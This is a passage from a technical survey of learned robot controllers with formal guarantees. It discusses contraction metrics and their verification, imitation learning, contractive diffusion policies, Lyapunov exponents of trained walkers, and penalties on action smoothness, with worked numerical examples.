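Wei and colleagues point out that the same condition covers model error if an engineer can bound the difference between the model and the real system and treat it as a disturbance. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* instead assumes that the physics is a weighted sum of known functions and estimates the weights from recorded data. If the data contain errors, many sets of weights fit the data, so the paper's robust version requires V to fall for all of the corresponding models.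 The guarantee depends on the list of functions being complete and the errors staying within the assumed limit.

### Region size and control cost

Controllers with equally large regions of attraction can differ greatly in cost. Suppose the motor of the one-number pole can supply a force of at most 1. As before, no controller can recover from a tilt of 5. The lowest-cost controller in the earlier table, k = 0.49, and the stiffest, k = 1.2, both recover from every tilt below 5, but under small random noise the stiffest has 2.2 times the cost. In this example, the lowest-cost controller already has the largest possible region, but a loss that rewards only region size would not favor it over the stiffest.

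Most of the experiments did not measure this cost. Ledesma Martin and Pauli report areas, running times and success rates, but no control cost. The main results of Li and colleagues also omit it, covering volume, success and verification time. Their loss encourages a quick return to the target, because W accumulates the distance from it, but has no term for control effort. Dai and colleagues compared their neural controller for a six-state quadrotor with an LQR by counting how many of 10,000 random starting states each brought to the target. The neural controller succeeded from 9,996 and the LQR from 8,078. The LQR's design did not account for the motors' limits, and many of its failures disappeared when Dai and colleagues raised those limits.

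Wei and colleagues measure effort on their pendulum as the integral of the squared torque. From 200 starting states on the edge of their certified region, their controller used 256 units on average, compared with 303 for the controller of Chang and colleagues and 354 for the LQR. It settled in 9.7 seconds on average, which was slower than the controller of Chang and colleagues (8.5 seconds) but faster than the LQR (11.4 seconds). All the runs started far from upright, on the edge of a region much larger than the other two methods could certify, so the figures do not show how much effort or time the controller needs in normal operation, when the pendulum stays close to its target.

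## Contraction: making trajectories converge

The Lyapunov functions in the previous sections prove that a system returns to one fixed target. But a drone's target moves along its flight path, and the path changes with every task. Contraction covers all such paths with one proof. A closed loop contracts if any two of its trajectories approach each other exponentially when they receive the same inputs. In discrete time, this means that

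|xₜ − yₜ| ≤ C·ρᵗ·|x₀ − y₀|

for some constant C and some ρ below 1. If y is the planned path, every other trajectory x converges to it.

The closed loop x_next = 0.5x + 0.3 sin x has slope 0.5 + 0.3 cos x, which always lies between 0.2 and 0.8. At each step, the gap between two trajectories is multiplied by the slope at some point between them, so it shrinks to at most 0.8 of its size. A gap of 1 therefore falls to at most 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11 in ten steps.

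If a disturbance of at most 0.1 acts on one of the two trajectories at every step, the next gap is at most 0.1 plus 0.8 times the current gap. A gap that starts at 0.5 or less never exceeds 0.5, and a larger one shrinks towards that limit. If separate disturbances of this size act on both trajectories, the limit is 1.

A Lyapunov function for one fixed point does not imply any of this. Consider

x_next = x(0.5 + 0.4 cos 3x) + v,

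where v is an input that moves the target. With v = 0, the bracket lies between 0.1 and 0.9, so V = x² falls at every step and every run converges to zero. With v ≈ 0.785, the system has a resting point at x ≈ 1.57. The slope there is about 2.4, so an error of 0.01 grows to 0.024 in one step, and the system cannot hold this target. Adding v to the sine example does not change its slope, so that loop converges to any path that v produces.

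### Measuring distance with a metric

Trajectories can converge even if the ordinary distance between them doesn't shrink at every step. The earlier loop x₁_next = 0.5x₁ + 2x₂, x₂_next = 0.5x₂ is linear, so a gap (δ₁, δ₂) between two trajectories follows the same equations as the state and can also grow at first. But if we define the squared length of a gap as δ₁² + 8δ₂², every gap becomes at least 3% shorter at each step.

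A contraction metric generalises this by letting the weights depend on the state. It is a matrix M(x) with positive eigenvalues, and the squared length of a small gap δ at x is δᵀM(x)δ. In continuous time, let J be the closed loop's Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of the state's rate of change. A small gap then changes at the rate Jδ. The closed loop contracts at rate λ if

Ṁ + MJ + JᵀM + 2λM ≼ 0

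at every state. Here Ṁ is the rate at which M changes along the trajectory, and ≼ 0 means that the matrix on the left has no positive eigenvalue. The length of every small gap then falls at least as fast as e^(−λt). Adding up small gaps along a path between two trajectories extends the result to large ones.

In Tedrake's example, x changes at the rate −x + x³, and all trajectories inside the region of attraction, |x| < 1, converge to zero. The Jacobian, −1 + 3x², is positive beyond |x| = 0.577, so nearby trajectories there separate at first. With the state-dependent metric M = 1/(1 − x²)³, however, the left side of the inequality is zero for λ = 1, so all trajectories inside the region of attraction contract at rate 1 in this metric.

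The guarantee is weaker in ordinary distance. If the eigenvalues of M lie between m₁ and m₂, a gap may first grow by a factor of up to √(m₂/m₁). In Tedrake's example, M ranges from 1 to 146 for |x| up to 0.9, which allows 12-fold growth, but a small gap that starts at 0.9 grows by a factor of at most 2.25. A sustained disturbance of size at most ε eventually causes a gap of at most √(m₂/m₁)·ε/λ, so training has to keep M's eigenvalues close together as well as make λ large.

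### Learning the controller and the metric together

Sun, Jha and Fan (2020), in *Learning Certified Control Using Contraction Metric*, train two networks together for systems of the form ẋ = f(x) + B(x)u. The controller receives the state x, the reference state x* and the reference input u*. It computes

u = w₂·tanh(w₁·(x − x*)) + u*,

where networks produce the matrices w₁ and w₂ from x and x*. When x = x*, the output is exactly u*, so the reference is itself a trajectory of the closed loop. The other network produces W, the inverse of M, in the form NᵀN + 0.1·I (I is the identity matrix), so that its eigenvalues are always at least 0.1.

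The loss is an average over random triples (x, x*, u*):

P(−C) + P(−C₁) + Σⱼ‖C₂ⱼ‖ + P(10·I − W).

P penalises matrices with negative eigenvalues. To compute P(A), the program draws random vectors p of length 1 and averages max(0, −pᵀAp). (The formula in the paper has min instead of max, but P would then lack the properties the paper requires of it.) The terms have the following purposes:

- C is the left side of the contraction inequality for the current controller and metric, so P(−C) penalises gaps that do not shrink fast enough.
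- C₁ = B⊥ᵀ(−∂_f W + FW + WFᵀ + 2λW)B⊥, where F is the Jacobian of f, ∂_f W is the change in W along f, and the columns of B⊥ span the directions that the input cannot push. In these directions the physics has to close the gap.
- C₂ⱼ = B⊥ᵀ(∂_{bⱼ}W − BⱼW − WBⱼᵀ)B⊥, where bⱼ is column j of B and Bⱼ is its Jacobian. If this is zero, the condition on C₁ doesn't depend on which input the controller chooses.
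- P(10·I − W) keeps the eigenvalues of W below 10, which limits the temporary growth of gaps to a factor of 10.

The term P(−C) is sufficient in principle, but when Sun and colleagues trained on it alone, the inequality held at only about 1% of samples. Adding the terms for C₁ and C₂ⱼ raised this to nearly 100%. Training requires no simulated runs because every term depends on a single triple. Sun and colleagues set λ to 0.5 for most systems, so if the inequality held everywhere, a sustained disturbance of size ε would cause a tracking error of at most 20ε.

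They compared the method with sum-of-squares programming, model predictive control, and reinforcement learning that used the same controller network as their method. Sum-of-squares programming finds a polynomial metric, but its controller must search for a shortest path in that metric at every step. The table shows the tracking error relative to its starting value, added up over the run. In 95% of runs, the total was at or below the figure given.

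| System | State variables | Learned metric and controller | Sum-of-squares | Predictive control | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical take-off aircraft | 6 | 0.659 | 0.975 | 0.892 | 0.735 |
| Quadrotor | 9 | 0.772 | 1.103 | 0.977 | 1.416 |
| Drone near the ground | 6 | 0.588 | – | 0.713 | 0.793 |
| Segway | 4 | 0.704 | – | – | 1.408 |

The learned controllers needed at most 0.41 milliseconds per step, compared with 3 to 13 for sum-of-squares and 2,000 to 3,500 for predictive control. Their advantage over reinforcement learning is small on the aircraft and large on the quadrotor and Segway, where reinforcement learning failed to find a good controller. Both methods did well on a pendulum, a cart-pole and two other simple systems. Each run began with a random tracking error, as if after a single push, so the table doesn't test the bound for sustained disturbances.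 The table also omits control effort.

Tsukamoto, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *A Theoretical Overview of Neural Contraction Metrics for Learning-based Control*, describe a method that separates the two tasks. They first calculate a good metric at sampled states by convex optimisation, a class of problems in which every local minimum is a global one. The calculation minimises the ratio m₂/m₁, because the bound on the tracking error grows with it. A network then learns to reproduce these metrics. For a constant metric and a constant B, the resulting control law is

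u = u* − R⁻¹BᵀM(x − x*),

where R is the weight on control effort. This has the same form as an LQR. When M varies with the state, the controller adds up the corresponding small corrections along a path from x* to x. The expensive optimisation happens before deployment, and the running controller only has to evaluate the network.

### Proving contraction over a region

A low loss at random samples does not prove contraction between them. Even at a sampled state, the random vectors in P can miss a violation. For example, if a matrix has five eigenvalues of 1 and a sixth of −0.1, fewer than one in a thousand random directions reveal the negative one.

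Sun and colleagues checked the contraction inequality on a grid for a car with four state variables. They estimated that the largest eigenvalue of its left side has a Lipschitz constant of 617. If the eigenvalue is −1 at the grid points, the points must be less than 0.0016 apart to ensure that it stays negative between them. The check covered tracking errors of up to 0.1 in each variable, but the test runs began with errors of up to 1. The check is also not a strict proof, because one part of the Lipschitz constant was the largest gradient found at 10,000 random points.

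Davydov (2025), in *Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning*, divides the region into boxes instead. For each box, interval arithmetic gives lower and upper bounds on every entry of the matrix in the contraction inequality. The program builds a worst-case matrix G from the upper bounds on the diagonal and the largest possible absolute values elsewhere. If G has no positive eigenvalue, neither does the original matrix anywhere in the box. For example, if both diagonal entries are −2 and the other entries lie between −1 and 1, G has eigenvalues −1 and −3, so the inequality holds throughout the box. The training loss adds up the positive eigenvalues of G over all boxes, so a loss of zero proves the inequality for the whole region.

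Davydov applied the method to a pendulum, starting with 256 boxes in a small region around the upright position and enlarging the region whenever the loss reached zero. After 20,000 training epochs, the certified region extended to 160° on either side of upright and to turning rates of 5.33 radians per second. For simplicity, he derived the test for λ = 0, which proves only that gaps between trajectories do not grow. The method also works with a positive λ, which is needed to prove convergence.

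The worst-case matrix can overestimate the largest eigenvalue. For example, a 10 × 10 matrix whose entries are all −1 has no positive eigenvalue, but its worst-case matrix has an eigenvalue of 8. Dividing the region into smaller boxes does not help, because the bounds on the entries are already exact. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov, 2026) replaces this test with one that finds the exact largest eigenvalue possible within given bounds on the entries. Checking every combination of lower and upper bounds for ten state variables would take more than 10³⁰ calculations. A theorem about interval matrices reduces this to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 calculations, which a GPU can run in parallel.

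They also rearrange the contraction inequality, because bound propagation treats repeated appearances of a variable as if they were independent and so can give different bounds for equivalent formulas. With a single state variable, M is the square of a number Θ. Suppose Θ lies between 0.5 and 1, its rate of change Θ̇ between −2 and −1.5, and J between −1 and 1, with λ = 0.5. The usual formula, 2Θ²J + 2ΘΘ̇ + 2λΘ², gives an upper bound of 1.5, which is too high to prove the inequality. Written as 2Θ(Θ̇ + Θ(J + λ)), the same expression gives an upper bound of 0, which proves it.

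With these changes, Harapanahalli and colleagues trained and certified a controller for a quadrotor with ten state variables in 644 seconds on a desktop GPU. It tracks a path (x*, u*) with

u = π(x) − π(x*) + u*,

which takes two evaluations of the network π and no search for a shortest path. The proof for this control law requires a metric whose lengths do not change when the input moves the state. Here the inputs directly drive the thrust and the three angles, so a metric that depends only on position and velocity meets the requirement.

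| Work | System (state variables) | Region checked | Rate λ | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Car (4) | Positions within 5, any heading, speeds of 1 to 2, tracking errors up to 0.1 | 0.1 | Grid with a Lipschitz constant of 617 |
| Davydov | Pendulum (2) | Angles within 160°, turning rates within 5.33 rad/s | 0 | 256 boxes at first, 20,000 epochs |
| Harapanahalli and colleagues | Quadrotor (10) | Positions within 10 m, velocities within 5 m/s, roll and pitch within 22.5°, yaw within 90°, thrust within a third of the weight | 0.1 | 100 boxes, 644 seconds with training |

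The result covers ten state variables, more than any Lyapunov proof in the previous section that used a system's actual equations, and the check was much faster. But the result is weaker, because it doesn't prove that trajectories stay in the region. A pendulum at the 160° edge that is still turning outwards leaves at once, and a quadrotor at the edge of its region can too. The contraction inequality applies only while both trajectories, and a shortest path between them, stay inside the region.

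To guarantee this, Harapanahalli and colleagues require a tube around the planned path to fit inside the region. Their simple version of this condition allows a starting error of at most 14% of the distance to the region's edge. Roll can vary by only 0.39 radians from level, so even for level flight the combined starting error (in metres, metres per second and radians) can be at most 0.056. The guaranteed return is also slow. With λ = 0.1 and metric eigenvalues between 1 and 50, the bound on the gap takes about 20 seconds to fall below the starting gap.

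The controller did better in simulation than these bounds suggest. It brought the quadrotor back to a knot-shaped path from 100 random starting states throughout the certified region, although some trajectories left the region on the way. The proof does not account for limits on the control inputs or guarantee that trajectories remain in the region. Harapanahalli and colleagues leave both to future work.

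### Imitating a contracting expert

Contraction also explains when small imitation errors stay small. The theorem mentioned in the first section shows that such errors can grow exponentially even if the system and the expert's closed loop are both stable. Suppose, for example, that one variable of a robot follows z_next = 0.5z + u, and the expert always keeps it at z = 0 with u = 0. An imitator that applies u = 0.7z matches every recorded action exactly, because the recordings contain only z = 0. But its closed loop is z_next = 1.2z, so an error of 0.001 grows past 1 in 38 steps.

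A contraction penalty evaluated away from z = 0 would correct this imitator, but more recordings of the same kind would not. If the penalty enforces a slope between −0.8 and 0.8, the response to z can be at most 0.3z. An action error of at most e per step then leaves the robot within 5e of where the contracting controller alone would take it. Computing the penalty requires a model of the system, which ordinary imitation doesn't need.

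The bound of Tsukamoto and colleagues covers the general case. Suppose the learned action differs from that of a contracting controller by at most e₀ + e₁·d, where d is the distance from the planned path, measured along a path between the two states. L is the Lipschitz constant of the physics with respect to the input, and r = √(m₂/m₁). The effective contraction rate is then λ − L·e₁·r, and the tracking error eventually falls to at most

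r·(L·e₀ + disturbance)/(λ − L·e₁·r).

With λ = 0.5, r = 10 and L = 1, the bound applies only if e₁ is below 0.05. If e₁ = 0.02 and e₀ = 0.01, the tracking error can still reach 0.33 without a disturbance. The expert's contraction therefore prevents exponential growth only if the imitator stays accurate away from the path. Tsukamoto and colleagues justify this assumption by noting that neural networks succeed on new data from almost the same distribution as the training data. A hard push may move the system outside that distribution.

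In one example, the survey *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (2022) trains a fast copy of a predictive controller together with a contraction metric, using 100 expert runs of ten seconds each. The copy followed a new path, and its distance from that path, measured in the learned metric, fell exponentially. One successful path is not enough to show how much the metric contributed.

Other methods learn the desired motion as a contracting dynamical system and use a lower-level controller to follow it. *Contractive Diffusion Policies* (Abyaneh, Morissette and colleagues, 2026) describes contraction as a more flexible requirement for this purpose than a Lyapunov function. The physical robot converges only if the lower-level controller follows the generated motion closely enough.

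These constraints reduce imitation accuracy when the expert's trajectories separate. Suppose an expert drives around an obstacle, so that a car 0.5 metres left of centre moves to 0.9 metres left, and one 0.5 metres right moves to 0.9 metres right. The gap grows from 1 to 1.8 metres. An imitator that multiplies every gap by at most 0.8 would leave the cars no more than 0.8 metres apart, so it must be wrong by at least 0.5 metres for at least one car. A different metric could allow the gap to grow for a while, but no contracting closed loop can keep the two groups apart permanently. If the demonstrations already converge fast enough, the constraints need not reduce accuracy.

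### Contractive diffusion policies

Diffusion policies are popular for imitation because they can represent several good actions for the same state, such as passing an obstacle on the left or right. To choose an action, a diffusion policy starts with random numbers and removes noise in steps. A network ε(a, s, t) predicts the noise in a partly cleaned action a, given the robot's state s and the noise level t. The action follows

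da/dt = f(t)a + h(t)ε(a, s, t)

from t = 1, which is pure noise, to t = 0. The noise schedule fixes f, which is negative, and h, which is positive.

Abyaneh and colleagues add a contraction penalty to the usual denoising loss to make nearby denoising paths converge, so that errors in the network or the numerical solver have less effect on the action. Let S be the symmetric part of the network's Jacobian with respect to the action. One version of the penalty is max(−β, λ_max(S) + f/h), where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue. Most of their experiments instead use the Frobenius norm ‖S + βI‖, with β = 0.1. The main setting that needs tuning is the penalty's weight, γ.

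Convergence of this kind does not imply that the robot's motion contracts. The two paths in the contraction condition are two candidate actions for the same robot state, and the condition does not constrain how the action changes with that state. Suppose a generator for the one-number pole repeatedly applies a_next = 0.5a − 0.05x while the tilt x stays fixed. The gap between any two candidate actions halves at each repetition, and both converge to a = −0.1x. But with that action the pole follows x_next = 1.2x − 0.1x = 1.1x, so it falls over. Less random variation in the actions can reduce a robot's jitter if its closed loop is already stable, but it cannot make an unstable loop stable.

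The paper's condition, λ_max(S) < −f/h, also has the direction of time wrong. It makes paths converge as t increases, but the sampler runs from t = 1 down to t = 0, so a network that meets the condition makes the sampler's paths separate. For example, if every demonstration contains the same action a₀, the ideal network is ε = (a − αa₀)/σ, where α and σ are the amounts of signal and noise at level t. Its sampler brings all paths together at a₀, which is perfect contraction. But the eigenvalues of S are 1/σ, which is greater than −f/h at every noise level, so this network never meets the condition.

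The code may use a different sign convention, and in two-dimensional examples the sampled actions did gather near the centre of each group of good actions. But if the code follows the formulas, any improvement must have another cause. For example, the penalty may make the network less steep, an effect the next section covers.

Adding Abyaneh and colleagues' penalty to an existing method raised its mean score on 14 offline reinforcement learning datasets from 61.2 to 65.7. One dataset, in which a robot arm performs kitchen tasks, accounts for 29% of that gain. On eight simulated manipulation tasks learned from human demonstrations, the average success rate rose from 64% to 78% with one network architecture. A stronger architecture reached 90%, compared with 88% for an ordinary diffusion policy. With only 10% of the data, the advantage over the other methods was clearer.

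Abyaneh and colleagues ran each policy 20 times on each of four tasks with a physical robot arm. The contractive policy solved three of the tasks and often had a higher success rate than the ordinary one, especially on harder tasks such as inserting a peg. In simulation, training with the penalty took 14% to 20% longer than training with the underlying methods alone.

These figures probably overstate the benefit somewhat, because Abyaneh and colleagues chose the best-performing penalty weight γ for each task from several values between 0.001 and 100. The chosen weights differed widely between tasks. Performance generally dropped when the penalty was too strong, and they warn that excessive contraction can merge distinct actions into one. Applying the penalty only in the late denoising steps may preserve more alternatives. In the main tests, they neither pushed the robot nor measured whether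 its trajectories converged, so the results are evidence about accuracy with limited data rather than recovery from a disturbance.

### Systems without a suitable metric

Some systems have no contraction metric for the whole task. Sun and colleagues found this for a simpler car with three state variables, whose speed is an input rather than a state variable. Since this car does not move without an input, f is zero and C₁ reduces to 2λB⊥ᵀWB⊥. The condition fails because it requires this matrix to have negative eigenvalues, and they are always positive. If the reference car stands still, a car slightly to one side of it cannot slide sideways, and small corrections to speed and steering do not close the gap. The car with four state variables avoids the problem because its speed is always between 1 and 2, so a small change in heading also moves it sideways.

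A pendulum has a similar limit at the bottom of its swing. A controller that reads only the pendulum's physical position cannot distinguish 181° from −179°. It must push nearly identical states in opposite directions to bring the pendulum upright by the shorter way from either side of the bottom. The trajectories then separate before meeting at the top, and if the control law is continuous, there must be a state between them from which the pendulum moves in neither direction. Davydov's certified region ends at 160°, so it excludes this state.

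Contact with the ground breaks the assumption that the physics is smooth. If two robot feet fall at 1 metre per second, one of them 1 millimetre higher than the other, and each stops when it lands, the higher foot lands one millisecond later. During that millisecond their speeds differ by 1 metre per second, although they were equal before. Halving the height gap halves how long this difference lasts, but not its size. Therefore, no metric with bounded eigenvalues can make the distance between the two states shrink continuously through the impact. The proof by Harapanahalli and colleagues requires continuously differentiable dynamics, so it does not cover walking or any other task in which contact makes the velocity jump.

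## Penalties on sensitivity and divergence

The contraction proofs described above do not apply when a robot makes contact with the ground, but an engineer can still simulate a walking robot twice from almost the same state and measure how fast the two runs separate. This rate is the divergence of the closed loop, and training can penalise it. Many projects instead penalise the sensitivity of the policy, which is how much the action changes when the observation changes. Sensitivity takes less computation and requires only the network and some observations, not a model of the robot.

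A policy's sensitivity does not determine whether nearby runs diverge. For the pole x_next = 1.2x + u, a policy u = −kx has the Lipschitz constant |k|, and each step multiplies the gap between two runs by 1.2 − k. Every linear policy with a gain k below 0.2 is therefore unstable, including the smoothest policy, u = 0, which lets the pole fall. The policies u = −0.7x and u = 0.7x are equally sensitive, but each step halves the gap under −0.7x and multiplies it by 1.9 under 0.7x.

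Low sensitivity guarantees convergence only if the system would converge without control. Suppose that at each step the physics alone multiplies the gap between two trajectories by at most p, and that a difference of 1 between their control inputs adds at most q to the gap. With a policy of Lipschitz constant L, each step then multiplies the gap by at most p + qL. If p = 0.9 and q = 1, any policy with L below 0.1 keeps the loop contracting. For an upright pole, p is above 1, so the policy has to respond to errors in the direction that reduces them.

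### The maximal Lyapunov exponent

The usual measure of divergence is the maximal Lyapunov exponent. If δ₀ is a tiny gap between two starting states and δₜ is the gap t steps later, then

λ = lim (t → ∞) lim (|δ₀| → 0) of (1/t)·ln(|δₜ|/|δ₀|).

For a linear loop x_next = ax, the Lyapunov exponent λ is ln|a|, so the halving loop (a = 0.5) has λ = −0.69 and a loop with a = 1.1 has λ = 0.095. Because λ is an average along one long run, a negative λ is a weaker condition than contraction, which limits the gap between any two runs at every moment. *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (2026) defines the Lyapunov time as 1/λ and describes it as the horizon beyond which predictions of the state become effectively meaningless.

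The pole can stay up even when the exponent is positive. Suppose the policy always pushes against the lean with a force of 0.1. For tilts to the right, x_next = 1.2x − 0.1, and for tilts to the left, x_next = 1.2x + 0.1. The slope is 1.2 on both sides, so λ = ln 1.2 = 0.18 and tiny gaps between trajectories keep growing. But from any tilt below 0.5, the pole ends up within 0.1 of upright and stays there, wobbling unpredictably. Bounded motion with a positive exponent is called chaos, and a policy that produces it can still earn a perfect reward.

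A low exponent doesn't imply recovery either, since two fallen robots lying motionless don't diverge. For a robot that walks well, the best realistic value is about zero, because after a push it returns to its gait but stays slightly ahead of or behind the undisturbed run by a constant amount.

### Chaos in trained walkers

In *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Young and Pugeault (2024) measured the Lyapunov exponents of policies trained only for reward. They used seven simulated tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite and three algorithms. SAC and TD3 are similar methods that train a policy without a model of the environment. Dreamer V3 learns such a model and trains the policy on runs simulated with it. For each policy, they tracked one displacement for each state variable, each of size 0.0001, over 1,000 steps. Every 10 steps they rescaled the displacements and made them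 perpendicular again, because they would otherwise all turn towards the fastest-growing direction.

Without any control, λ was zero in every task. SAC and TD3 made it negative on three simple tasks, a point mass and two versions of the cart-pole, where the policy is rewarded for holding the system in one place. Dreamer V3 was slightly chaotic even on these tasks, and its cart-pole kept circling within the high-reward region, much like the pole with the constant push. On the four tasks with 18 state variables, three with a two-legged walker and one with a running "cheetah", λ was positive with all three algorithms. In one SAC run, changing the walker's initial torso angle by 0.0005 degrees made the run clearly different after 50 steps. The total reward also varied widely with the size of such tiny changes, although the policy did well on average.

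Chaos can also make training harder. Young and Pugeault cite a theorem by Wang, Herbert and Gao that the discounted return is a fractal function of the policy's weights when λ exceeds −ln γ, which is 0.01 for γ = 0.99. The change in return is then bounded only by a constant times the size of the weight change raised to the power (−ln γ)/λ. For Dreamer V3 on the Walker Stand task, λ is 0.169 and the power is 0.06, so making an update a thousand times smaller lowers the bound by only a third.

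### Penalising the variance of imagined runs

To reduce the divergence, Young and Pugeault added a penalty to Dreamer V3's policy loss. From the same starting state, the learned model imagines three runs, each with its own random draws of actions and outcomes. The penalty is

Σₜ [Var(Sₜ) + Var(Hₜ)],

where Sₜ contains the three predicted states at step t, Hₜ contains the three internal states of the model, and the sum covers the 15 steps that Dreamer V3 imagines ahead. If the runs spread apart, the penalty grows.

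The table gives averages over three training runs per task. Young and Pugeault measured the rewards and exponents without noise, then tested six of the tasks with random errors added to every observation.

| Task | Exponent before | Exponent after | Reward before | Reward after | Reward under sensor noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointmass | 0.033 | −0.028 | 870 | 881 | – |
| Cartpole Balance | 0.025 | 0.023 | 979 | 971 | Improved |
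| Cartpole Swingup | 0.015 | 0.024 | 781 | 866 | Improved |
| Walker Stand | 0.169 | 0.065 | 973 | 962 | Similar |
| Walker Walk | 0.161 | 0.141 | 949 | 951 | Improved |
| Walker Run | 0.135 | 0.111 | 646 | 698 | Improved |
| Cheetah Run | 0.034 | 0.028 | 738 | 675 | Similar |

The exponent λ fell on six of the seven tasks, usually with little loss of reward, although reward on Cheetah Run fell 8%. Most of the policies remained chaotic. λ fell the most on Walker Stand, where a gap of 0.0001 growing at the average rate would reach size 1 in about 141 steps of a 1,000-step episode, instead of 55.

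The gains in reward under noise do not match the changes in the exponent. With the penalty, Walker Stand's exponent fell sharply but its reward under noise stayed about the same, while Cartpole Swingup did better under noise even though its exponent rose. With three training runs per task, some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. But the mismatch also suggests that the penalty improves robustness partly by some means other than reducing divergence.

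One reason is that the variance of imagined runs is only a proxy for λ, since it depends on how much randomness enters at each step as well as on how fast gaps grow. Summed over 15 steps, the variance is 19.6 for a converging loop with a = 0.5 and noise of standard deviation 1, but only 3.8 for a diverging loop with a = 1.1 and noise of standard deviation 0.1. A policy can therefore lower the penalty by acting less randomly or by staying where the model is confident. Young and Pugeault describe the agent as optimising its confidence in its future runs together with its reward, which could help under sensor noise even when λ does not fall.

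The estimate is also rough, because the standard error of a variance computed from three normally distributed samples is as large as the variance itself. The method therefore relies on averaging over many starting states. Fifteen steps are too few to reveal slow divergence: at λ = 0.024, a gap widens by only 43% in that time. Young and Pugeault acknowledge that the imagined runs may converge while the real ones separate where the learned model is wrong.

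### Fine-tuning towards a reference run

A follow-up by Young and Pugeault (2026), in *GIFT*, drops the variance and works with any reinforcement learning algorithm. It attributes the chaos to rewards that leave much of the state free. The reward for Humanoid Walk, for example, constrains only the torso's height, angle and speed, so nothing tells the policy to correct the rest of the body. The remedy starts with an ordinary trained policy, runs it from 128 starting states and keeps the run with the highest reward as a reference. Training then continues with a new reward:

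1/((κd)² + 1), with κ² = 17/3.

To compute d, the program finds the point of the reference run closest to the current observation, takes the point after it as the target, and measures how far the next observation lands from this target. The reward is 1 at d = 0 and 0.15 at d = 1. Since d covers every observed variable, the policy has to control the whole observed state. The target depends on the current observation rather than on elapsed time, so a delayed robot does not have to catch up.

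With SAC, the exponent fell by factors of 8 to 56 on three walker and three humanoid tasks. On Humanoid Walk, it fell from 0.192 to 0.003, and the reward rose from 920 to 940. The unmodified humanoid often fell over, and the fine-tuned one fell less often. The largest drop in reward that Young and Pugeault report for SAC, from 759 to 735 on Walker Run, is within the uncertainty of the three training runs.

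The paper also claims a roughly tenfold reduction in the exponent for a second algorithm, PPO, but its figures don't support this. PPO's exponents fell by factors of 1.3 to 3.2 on five tasks and rose slightly on Walker Walk, where the reward dropped from 961 to 904. On Humanoid Stand, PPO scored only 84 out of 1,000 before fine-tuning, which lowered the reward to 13 and the exponent from 0.012 to 0.004. Even the best run of a policy that can't stand is presumably a fall, so fine-tuning probably made the fall more repeatable.

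The experiments measure how a single tiny displacement grows. They don't test the policies with sensor noise or pushes, so it is unclear whether the much lower exponents make the policies better at recovering. Young and Pugeault also warn that convergence may be poor if the robot starts far from the conditions of the reference run.

### Where divergence is useful

A single exponent can't show where in the state space runs separate. Nasir and Zenati (2025), in *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Reinforcement Learning Safety and Robustness Verification*, therefore compute a separate value for each starting state s over a fixed number of steps T, the finite-time Lyapunov exponent:

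σ(s) = (1/T)·ln(largest factor by which a tiny gap at s grows in T steps).

If σ is at most σ_max throughout a convex region, two runs that start there are at most e^(σ_max·T) times as far apart after T steps as at the start. With σ_max = 0.1 and T = 20, a starting gap below 0.0135 keeps the final gap below 0.1. As with the Lyapunov condition, computing σ only on a grid does not prove the bound.

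High values of σ often form ridges that separate different outcomes. Nasir and Zenati treat a strong ridge around an obstacle as a sign of safety, because it means the policy steers nearby runs away from the obstacle. A penalty on divergence at every state would work against this by favouring a robot that treats all starting positions alike over one that passes an obstacle on whichever side is nearer. Contraction conflicted with the two groups of cars in the same way.

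### Penalising changes in the action

Penalties on the policy's sensitivity are much more common in robotics, mainly because they reduce jerky motor commands. Mysore and colleagues introduced one of the best-known methods, Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness (CAPS), in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2020). CAPS subtracts two terms from the reinforcement learning objective. The temporal term grows with the difference between the actions at consecutive states, and the spatial term with the difference between the actions at a state and at a random nearby state. They expected the temporal term to be enough when the simulation matches reality well, and the spatial term to help when the two differ.

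According to *Image-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Autonomous Miniature Racing Car* (2023), CAPS made quadrotor control much smoother and reduced power consumption. *Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) leaves out the spatial term because the temporal one had more influence on smoothness in the CAPS experiments. But Mysore and colleagues included the spatial term for robustness to model error, so its smaller effect on smoothness is not a good reason to drop it.

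*L2C2* (2022) warns that too strong a penalty may prevent the learner from finding the optimal policy. The temporal term links each action to the next, so over a run it pulls the policy towards a constant action. *L2C2* also distinguishes a global Lipschitz limit from a local one, which can vary between regions and so allow a sharp response where the task needs it.

The pole illustrates the effect of such a penalty. For a linear policy, the spatial term is proportional to k². If training minimises J + 100k², where J is the average cost from the earlier example, the gain k falls from 0.49 to 0.30. In the table, σ is the standard deviation of random sensor noise, and ζ is the largest error that an attacker can add to each reading.

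| Property | Without penalty (k = 0.49) | With penalty (k = 0.30) |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost J | 6.86 | 9.88 |
| Steps until a push falls to 5% | 9 | 28 |
| Jitter of the motor command | 0.59σ | 0.37σ |
| Jitter of the tilt | 0.69σ | 0.69σ |
| Largest tilt under attack | 1.7ζ | 3.0ζ |
| Weakest motor that still balances the pole | 41% of nominal force | 66% |

The penalty makes the commands 38% smoother, but the pole shakes just as much, because sensor errors accumulate for longer when the loop returns to balance slowly. An attacker who constantly shifts the sensor reading by ζ in one direction can tilt the pole by kζ/(k − 0.2), which grows as k falls towards 0.2. For a system that is stable without control, x_next = 0.9x + u, the displacement is kζ/(k + 0.1), and the lower gain reduces it from 0.83ζ to 0.75ζ. A smoother policy may therefore resist sensor attacks better or worse, depending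 on how much the system needs feedback.

### Worst-case changes and gradient penalties

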